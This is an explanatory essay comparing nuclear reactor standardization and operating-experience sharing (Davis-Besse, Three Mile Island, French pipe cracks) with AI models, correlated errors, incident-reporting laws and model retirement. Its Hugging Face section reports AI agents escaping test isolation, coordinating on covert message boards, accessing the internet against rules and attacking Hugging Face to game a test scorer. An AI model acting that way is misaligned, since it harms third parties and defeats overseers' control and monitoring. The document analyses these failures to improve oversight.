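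French planners also knew that a problem in one unit could spread to the rest of its series and require expensive changes to all of them. OTA included this among the drawbacks of standardization it reported from France in 1981.

### What the statistical studies measured

Joskow and Rozanski's *The Effects of Learning by Doing on Nuclear Plant Operating Reliability* (1979) found that nuclear plants ran more reliably as experience accumulated. Lester and McCabe's *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (1993) compared the operating performance of American and French plants. It concluded that American performance had suffered considerably, partly because the United States used several types of reactor and partly because few of its sites had more than one unit. French plants had benefited from standard designs and from sites with several reactors.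 Some of the French advantage may therefore come from having similar reactors at the same site, rather than across the country.

These studies concern how well plants produce electricity, which is related to safety but not the same thing. A plant that breaks down less often probably has more reliable equipment. But an owner can also increase output by putting off an inspection that may be the only way to find a crack before a pipe breaks.

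The most detailed estimates concern construction costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, used 128 observations from the United States and France, counting each pair of French reactors as one because the published French costs covered pairs. They estimated one equation for cost and another for building time. Cost and building time affect each other because delays cost money, but an owner can also spend more to finish sooner. To separate these effects, they used expected growth in electricity demand, which gives an owner a reason to hurry but should not directly change construction costs.

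They found that, other things being equal, the second reactor of a given model built by the same engineering firm costs 12.4 percent less than the first. They also describe this estimate as a saving of 0.124 percent for every 1 percent of additional experience, which would mean that doubling a firm's experience with a model saves only about 8 percent. In either case, the saving required the same firm and the same model. Experience with other models, whether the firm's own or its competitors', was associated with longer construction times. The published version of *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* also found direct savings only for models built by the same engineering firm.

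The variety of reactors under construction also affected how long they took to build. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured variety by squaring each model's share of the reactors being built in a country and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if all the reactors are the same model, 0.5 for two equally common models and 0.25 for four. They estimate that going from four models to two would shorten construction by about 13 percent, which in turn lowers the cost.

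They found a similar effect on building time in a larger set of reactors from six countries, but building times also differed widely between countries. Britain had the least variety on this measure and took an average of 8.6 years to build a reactor, while Japan had much more variety and took about 4 years.

French construction costs rose even though France built its reactors in series. The most plausible reading is that repetition held costs down while other factors, including design changes, pushed them up. Grubler estimates that real costs rose by a factor of about 2.5, even excluding the last four reactors. Costs also rose across the three 900-megawatt series, although these were close copies of one another. Grubler had to infer the cost of individual reactors from EDF's annual spending, whereas Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel could use figures published in 2012 and further data from EDF.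 They still found that French costs more than doubled between 1980 and 2000, while American costs rose by a factor of almost 14 between 1972 and 1989.

Cheaper reactors are not necessarily safer, and may even be less safe. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that construction costs rose as a country accumulated more nuclear patents. Their explanation is that much nuclear innovation was aimed at safety and made reactors safer but more expensive. If they are right, an owner who keeps building an old design saves money partly by forgoing safety improvements.

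None of this demonstrates that standard plants have fewer accidents. OTA considered the safety benefits "intuitively valid" but found that nobody had demonstrated them unambiguously and that the few relevant examples had other possible explanations. Accident records alone would make a benefit very hard to demonstrate. Suppose that standardization halves the frequency of core damage, from once in 10,000 reactor-years to once in 20,000. Over 20,000 reactor-years, roughly the world's entire experience, we would expect two accidents without standardization and one with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The case for a safety benefit therefore rests mainly on the mechanisms, which are convincing. OTA also thought that a well-run custom plant could be safer than a badly run standard one.

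### The same cracks in several French reactors

Building many reactors to one design also repeats its mistakes. American owners had already found this out with boiling water reactors, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel. Inspectors checked the feedwater nozzles of 21 similar reactors and found cracks in 18. The designers of two widely used types of containment had overlooked some of the forces that an accident could produce, an error that affected 35 plants.

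The French case was more expensive. In 2021 EDF carried out a ten-year inspection of Civaux 1, one of the four N4 reactors. Ultrasonic tests showed signs of damage near welds in the pipes that inject emergency cooling water. The previous inspection, in 2011, had found no defect there, according to EDF (2023). EDF cut out the affected sections, and a laboratory confirmed stress corrosion, which is cracking that occurs when metal is under tension in a corrosive environment.

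The French nuclear regulator, ASN, explained in its report on 2022 that engineers knew about stress corrosion from other parts of French reactors but had not expected it in these pipes, which were made of stainless steel that was supposed to resist it. The cracks weakened the pipes and could have made them break under severe mechanical stress. This was especially worrying because the pipes belonged to systems that cool the reactor in an accident or after a shutdown.

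EDF shut down the other three N4 reactors in November and December 2021 (EDF, *Universal Registration Document 2021*) and found similar signs in all of them. It also found cracks at Penly 1, which belongs to the P'4 series. By May 2022 EDF was inspecting 12 reactors for stress corrosion (EDF, *Update nuclear on May 18th 2022*). In August, 32 of France's 56 reactors were offline for routine maintenance or corrosion checks (SpaceWar, 2022). Output for the year was 279 terawatt-hours, down 81.7 terawatt-hours, or 23 percent, from 2021 (EDF, *Universal Registration Document 2022*).

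The cracks caused only part of this loss. ASN notes that EDF had already planned a major overhaul of the fleet and had postponed some maintenance during the pandemic. But the cracks made a difficult year much worse, at a time when Europe was short of gas. ASN concluded that the country needs safety margins, meaning spare capacity in its electricity supply as well as in the plants themselves.

The similarity of the reactors helped EDF respond. Once it had found cracks at Civaux 1, it knew where to look in the others and could plan the same repair for a whole series. It decided to replace the vulnerable pipes in all the P'4 reactors without waiting to find cracks in each one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking* fairly describes the episode as showing the "mixed blessings" of building in series. The differences between the series also helped, because the flaw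 did not affect the whole fleet equally. Checks on the emergency injection pipes at Chinon B3, an older 900-megawatt reactor, found no stress corrosion.

A public report on EDF's maintenance, available from Vie publique, calls the cracks a generic fault, meaning a flaw in a shared design and so in every unit built to it. It also says EDF discovered them by chance. Years later, in its report on 2025, the regulator, now called ASNR, counted more than 80 significant cracks so far, some serious enough to raise doubts about the strength of the pipes, although it considered the situation under control.

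Suppose an owner has 50 reactors, and any design has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that forces every reactor built to it to shut down. If all 50 designs are different and their flaws are independent, the owner should expect to lose one reactor and will almost certainly not lose ten. If all 50 share one design, the expected loss is still one reactor, but there is a 2 percent chance of losing all 50 at once. Closer review of the single design might reduce this chance to 1 percent, which would halve the expected loss, but the owner could still lose all 50. OTA opposed building every American reactor to a single design partly because of such shared risks.

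### Identical copies of an AI model

A leading AI model is more uniform than any fleet of reactors. Its developer trains one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and runs identical copies for a very large number of users. Any flaw in the weights is therefore present in every copy. The copies can still behave differently, because people give them different instructions and tools and because models usually pick their words with some randomness.

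Because every copy of an AI model has the same weights, developers get some of the benefits of standardization in a strong form. A tester who examines one copy is examining the same weights that everyone else uses. When one user finds a fault, the developer can look for it in the model as a whole, without working out which customers have the same parts. The developer can also correct all the copies it runs almost at once, but it cannot change copies that other people have already downloaded.

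France also benefited from building the same design repeatedly over many years, which AI developers do not do. A developer may run a million copies of a model, but it designs and trains that model only once. The copies all share one design and start work at about the same time, but the developer usually offers a new model in their place within months.

The construction studies suggest why this could matter. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data, a firm saved money directly when it built the same reactor model again, but its experience with other models did not help. The comparison with AI is limited because building a reactor is very different from training an AI model, and the study measured costs, not safety. AI developers also reuse much more of their previous work than a reactor builder could. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a company's experience with its old models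 will automatically make the next one more reliable.

Uniformity also makes it important to have a backup. When EDF stopped the N4 reactors, it could still run reactors of older designs. A company that relies on one AI model could similarly keep a second one from another developer as a backup, or use it to check the first model's answers. Both plans work only if the models tend to fail on different things.

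When different AI models get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which the models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

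Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers used a similarity measure that accounts for this. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

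To see how much this could weaken a cross-check, suppose that two models each get 5 percent of four-option questions wrong and that a user trusts an answer only when both models give it. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer about once in 1,200 questions. If instead the second model is wrong on 40 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer about once in 83 questions, or 14 times as often. The cross-check still helps, because one model alone would be wrong once in 20 questions, but it helps much less than the user might think.

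Some of the correlation may come from flawed test questions. Questions can be ambiguous, and sometimes the official answer is wrong. As models improve, they get most of the sound questions right, so a growing share of their remaining "errors" may come from bad questions, on which good models would naturally agree. Other shared errors probably come from training on much of the same text. Telling the two apart would require checking the questions carefully, and it matters because a faulty answer key is a problem for the testers, not for the people who use the models.

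Multiple-choice mistakes are also very different from the failures that people worry about most. Two models could make the same errors in chemistry but differ completely in whether they would deceive their users. Still, their dangerous failures are not necessarily independent just because different companies built them. This matters especially when developers use one model to monitor another, since the monitor may miss exactly the cases in which the other model goes wrong.

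When reactors share a flaw, finding it in one is a reason to check the others. EDF, for example, found the French cracks first in one series and then in another. Similarly, if different AI models tend to fail in the same ways, a failure in one company's model gives other companies a reason to check theirs, provided they hear about it.

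## Collecting and sharing operating experience

On September 24, 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio went through the same opening steps and recovered. The plant's owner reported the event to the NRC within two weeks. Engineers at the company that had made both reactors saw how dangerous it could have been, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

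### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the two plants with nearly identical reactors. Davis-Besse was new and still working up to full power. A false signal from a control system cut off the water to one of its steam generators, the pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stayed open. The NRC's later study of precursors attributes this to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The pressure then fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to an event report in the NRC's files.

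Falling pressure suggested that the reactor was losing water, but the water level in the pressurizer, the tank beneath the relief valve, suggested the opposite. As steam escaped through the valve, water moved up into the tank, so its level rose while the rest of the system lost water. Operators had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, so the Davis-Besse crew shut off the emergency pumps. The crew at Three Mile Island, also misled by the pressurizer level, later did the same. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, has since defended them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

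After about 20 minutes, Derivan's crew realized that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at 9.5 percent of full power, so it had little decay heat, and the fuel was unharmed. Three Mile Island was close to full power when its accident began, and its crew took more than two hours to close the equivalent valve.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, heard about the Davis-Besse event the same day, according to his testimony in the NRC's files. That November he suggested giving customers clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency pumps running. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The staff who dealt with customers worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem by filling the whole system with water.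 They asked for advice, but the question was still unresolved when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months after Dunn's warning.

President Carter's commission on the accident found that others had seen the danger too. An NRC employee had pointed out in January 1978 that operators might make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, had analyzed the misleading water level and sent his work to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither alerted the other plants.

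Three Mile Island also had its own warning. On March 29, 1978, its relief valve opened and stayed open after a fuse blew, according to the NRC's precursor study. The owner then added a light in the control room, but it showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, not whether it had closed. The operators relied on that light during the accident a year later.

### Event reports, INPO and WANO

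In 1977 the American nuclear industry already had a reporting system, but it had no people whose job was to read the reports, work out which ones mattered and make sure that other plants acted on them. In 1979 the NRC set up an office to analyze operating data, and since 1984 a regulation has listed the events that owners must report. Owners must telephone the NRC within hours about the more urgent events and now have 60 days to send a written report. Many reportable events harm no one, such as a shutdown or the discovery that a backup system would not have worked. Anyone can search the written reports on the NRC's website.

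The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They had a strong common interest in preventing another accident, because one at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. INPO's staff screen events from the whole industry and send out recommendations, and its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, check whether each plant has acted on them. INPO keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential. This makes it easier for a plant to be frank with INPO, but it leaves outsiders with less information about how well the system works.

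The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed in 1989, three years after the accident at Chernobyl. It extended INPO's approach to operators around the world, who exchange event reports and visit one another's plants. The Chernobyl accident also had a precursor. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. The designers knew about the problem and planned changes, but had not made them at Chernobyl by 1986.

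### How one event led to changes at other plants

Davis-Besse had another serious event on June 9, 1985. The main pumps that supplied its steam generators stopped, an operator pressed the wrong buttons while starting the backup system, and both backup pumps shut themselves down. Two motor-driven valves also failed to reopen. Staff ran to the equipment and got it working by hand, restoring the flow of water before the fuel was damaged.

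The NRC sent a team to investigate, and its analysts used a method called precursor analysis to estimate how close the event had come to core damage. They take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose a relief valve has stuck open, operators fail to close the valve behind it one time in 20, and emergency cooling fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the event had a one in 200 chance of ending in core damage. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse in 1985 was about one in 100.

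This calculation helps analysts decide which reports deserve attention. For the original precursor study, researchers reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, fewer than one in a hundred. Most of the other reports described minor faults, which are still useful for estimating how often equipment fails.

The investigators of the 1985 event concluded from the plant's history that its owner had a record of only superficially examining equipment problems and lessons from operating experience. Reports from other plants showed that motor-driven valves had been failing there too, often because someone had set a switch wrongly. The NRC told other owners about the event in July. In November it asked them to check the switch settings on certain important valves, and in 1989 it extended the checks to all motor-driven valves with a safety function.

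NRC's *Issue 125* examines whether each of the other lessons applied at other plants. One concerned the engineers who advise the operators during an emergency. The NRC found that at most plants they were in the control room or immediately available, so it dropped this as a general issue and dealt with three deficient plants separately. Another concerned relief valves. Davis-Besse's valve was controlled electrically, while many other plants used compressed air, so the staff could not assume that its faults were typical.

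### Estimating failure rates from many plants

A single plant seldom sees enough failures to establish how reliable its equipment is. Suppose that plants across the country have tested one type of valve 20,000 times and seen 20 failures, so its probability of failure on demand is one in 1,000. One plant tests its valves 100 times in a year and sees one failure. That result alone suggests a rate of one in 100. But a plant with typical valves has almost a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 tests.

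Analysts therefore combine the national record with the plant's own. They might give the national record the weight of two failures in 2,000 tests, rather than 20 in 20,000, because plants maintain their valves differently. Adding the plant's one failure in 100 tests gives three failures in 2,100 tests, or one in 700. This estimate is higher than the national rate of one in 1,000 but much lower than the plant's own rate. As the plant collects more data, its own record counts for more.

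Pooling records from many plants is even more useful for failures that disable several machines at once, such as a maintenance mistake repeated on both backup pumps. These are so rare that decades of records from one plant might not show how often they happen.

The NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how Idaho National Laboratory makes such estimates from operating records. The laboratory codes events from the whole industry and uses them to update the failure rates in the NRC's risk models. INPO's database of equipment failures and the NRC's raw data are proprietary, but the NRC publishes the general results. Estimating failure rates requires knowing how often equipment worked as well as how often it failed.

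### How much of the improvement came from sharing

American plants became much more dependable after 1980. INPO counted about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year) at a typical reactor in 1980, and none by about 2000. The NRC's separate count of significant events fell from nearly one per reactor a year in the late 1980s to fewer than one for every ten reactors a year by the end of the 1990s.

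Sharing experience probably helped, because many recommendations targeted these failures. But much else changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, utilities improved training and bought more simulators, and the NRC required many changes to equipment. Dozens of reactors started up in the 1980s, and new reactors tend to shut down often until their staff find the early faults. Owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, and some removed automatic triggers that had shut down their reactors unnecessarily. That reduced the number of shutdowns but didn't make a real fault any less likely to cause a serious accident.

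Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar utilities that didn't join. The trend is good evidence that the industry got better at running reactors, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from reading one another's reports.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the chain reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure there. The NRC later estimated that the chance of this leading to core damage during the preceding year had been about six in 1,000.

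Operators had plenty of warning from other plants. Boric acid had corroded the outside of a reactor vessel's lid at Turkey Point in Florida in 1987, and the NRC wrote to owners about such corrosion the next year. French engineers found cracks in similar nozzles in 1991. In 2001, after inspectors found a more dangerous type of crack at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February.

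There were also signs inside the plant, where boric acid had been piling up on the lid for years and rust kept clogging the filters of the radiation monitors. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the owner and the industry had all failed to adequately review and follow up on relevant operating experience. Unlike in 1977, the warnings had reached the plant, but its managers attributed the deposits to leaks from less important joints higher up and did not clean the lid well enough to see what was underneath.

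Even with event reports, INPO and precursor analysis in place, an owner could put off an inspection that would have reduced its production. INPO and the NRC could have insisted on the inspection, but they had also underestimated the danger.

### Who has to report an AI incident

California was the first American state to require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to report serious incidents. Its law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's rules take effect in January 2027, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes the Code's deadlines. The table compares these duties with those of American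 reactor owners.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor regulations | Plant owners | Listed events, many of them harmless | NRC | Hours if urgent; written report within 60 days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State government | 72 hours |
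| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The deadlines for AI companies are quite strict, and California requires notice within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The AI rules differ from the nuclear rules mainly in what counts as an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and only if the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.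 A company may need a long investigation to establish all this, and Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 injured nobody, so a rule based on harm would not have covered it. The EU Code is closer to the nuclear approach. It requires a root cause analysis, updates every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Signatories must also report patterns linked to a serious incident, such as near misses, but a near miss on its own does not trigger the reporting deadlines.

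The US government is still developing rules for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's AI task force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately, then asked a defense official to design a process for doing so. Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed a law that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

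Incident reports are of little use to other developers if the government does not share them. Both California and New York exempt them from their public records laws. Under the California Legislature's text, officials may share reports with the federal government and other state bodies, but other developers are not listed as recipients. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary without company names. This may help lawmakers follow the overall trend, but a developer checking for a fault that another developer reported needs prompt access to the technical details.

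Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only the exchange of information, while INPO also sends people to check whether its members have acted on what they learn.

Public databases collect incidents too, mostly from the news. The OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, runs one in which an AI system writes the summaries. Its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in a single paragraph. Such a database can alert people to a type of failure, but it can't supply failure rates, because nobody reports how many similar tasks ended without trouble. The number of entries could rise because models are behaving worse, more people are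 using them or journalists are paying more attention.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 measured how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments but got out. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that this incident also had precursors.

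In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. The security team rebuilt the service and fixed the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face's systems.

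As at Babcock & Wilcox, some people had the information weeks or months earlier, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. At OpenAI, they all worked for the same company. A reporting law alone could not have fixed that, but a duty to report near misses might have given someone a reason to combine the information.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on July 21. A California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the news site Mission Local reports. The European rules may have worked better. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, though similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*,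 but the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI voluntarily invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, who spent six days at its offices. Their only payment was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They were looking for a way to fool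 the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. In 1985, the NRC's team had blamed Davis-Besse's owner for its superficial handling of earlier faults, but METR's investigators had no mandate to reach a similar conclusion about OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

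The three investigators had far too much evidence to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule out that it had. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. This was a sensible way to handle a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators could not question it or find out what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

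Both reports came out on August 26. METR's was 91 pages and OpenAI's 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more strictly, extending its monitoring, and training models to stop when a task is impossible. It also wrote clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and it slowed some development work. OpenAI found that its latest monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

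This investigation was serious for a voluntary one and produced far more than any state law required, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams quotes two experts who note that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony, roughly the power the NRC has over a reactor owner.

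### Which lessons outlast the model

The research model responsible for most of the attack is locked away, so the value of this experience now depends on how much of it applies to other models. Some of it plainly does. OpenAI told the maker of the shared service about one of the flaws the agents had exploited, and a fix protects other customers whichever models they run. The rules about passing on concerns would be just as useful with a completely different model.

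The lesson about impossible tasks should also apply to later models. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those agents discussed on the message board. A test designer can remove broken tasks, or give agents a way to report them, without knowing the next model's disposition. This may not prevent every future break-in, since an agent could find other reasons to cheat, but it removes a strong incentive.

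Lessons about training are less certain to carry over. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messages began because it had trained models to work together on some tasks, and this behavior spread to tasks where they were supposed to work alone. A later model trained similarly might develop the same behavior. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so the cause is probably not specific to one model.

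Findings about how often a model misbehaves go out of date fastest. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model tries to compromise computer systems during this kind of evaluation. The instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is useful to know about the models OpenAI tested, but a new model could have a different rate and respond differently to the same instructions. OpenAI can reuse the test but will have to run it again on each new model.

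In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR favors assessing risk across a whole company at regular intervals over assessing a single model when it is released. Reviewers could then check whether the company still isolates its tests and acts on its alerts, even after it has replaced every model involved in the original incident.

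## How often AI models are replaced, and what changes each time

A company's findings about a model go out of date sooner when it replaces its models faster. The table covers eight leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The retirement dates apply to the API, the interface other companies' software uses to access a model. They come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns and, for Google, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page on a site that tracks models. The last column shows how long each model was in service before its company released its next main model.

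| Model | Released | Retires | Months in service | Months until successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.0 | March 14, 2023 | November 6, 2024 | 20 | 4 (Claude 2) |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 4, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 | 4 (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 24, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 | 3 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| OpenAI o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 | 4 (GPT-5) |
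| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 | 2 (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 | 5 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 | 4 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 | 3 (GPT-5.1) |

The models in the table average about 16 months in service, but each had a successor within two to five months. An American reactor's first licence can last 40 years, about 29 times as long as the average model's service life. France started a new reactor series about every two and a half years between 1971 and 1984, so the typical gap between French designs was longer than any of these models stayed in service.

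France sometimes introduced new designs quickly too, beginning its first 1,330-megawatt reactors only a year after starting its third 900-megawatt series. But it has kept the smaller reactors running alongside the larger ones for decades. AI developers also run old and new models side by side, but usually for only about a year.

A model can also have different service lives for different users. According to gend.co's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*, OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT by February 2026, when the model was about six months old. Companies using it through the API got ten more months.

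The overlap between old and new models gives customers time to compare them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and advises customers to run the same requests on both models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. But the recommended replacement is often several versions ahead. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8, skipping 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. A customer who moves only when forced to gets all the changes at once, even though the developer may see each version as a modest upgrade.

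Retiring a model also makes it harder to learn from. When EDF found cracks in one reactor, it could inspect older ones. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Until it does, if someone discovers a new kind of failure, only Anthropic can check whether Claude Opus 4 had it.

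### Four sizes of change

The smallest change is an update to a model already in service. OpenAI's API, for example, offers versions of GPT-4o dated August 6 and November 20, 2024, under the same name. A company can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while Mythos is for approved organizations working in those fields. Experience with Fable should be good evidence of how well Mythos reasons, but much weaker evidence of what people will do with Mythos when they can ask for things that Fable refuses.

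A larger change is new post-training on the same base model, the text predictor produced by the first stage of training. Outsiders once had to guess whether two models shared a base, but they have had better evidence since OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026 and Anthropic published its own in December.

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

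loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that predicted every token perfectly would score zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's score at about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scores 0.761, which corresponds to about 47 percent.

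*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that a model's pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Two models with the same loss but very different abilities therefore probably differ in their post-training. The best example is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's charts. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149.

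Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. "Claude 3.6" is a nickname, because Anthropic gave the June and October 2024 models the same name, so a model's name doesn't reliably show how much has changed.

Equal loss suggests, but does not prove, that two models share a base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4 have similar losses, but GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently, so OpenAI almost certainly did not build it by simply continuing to train GPT-4.

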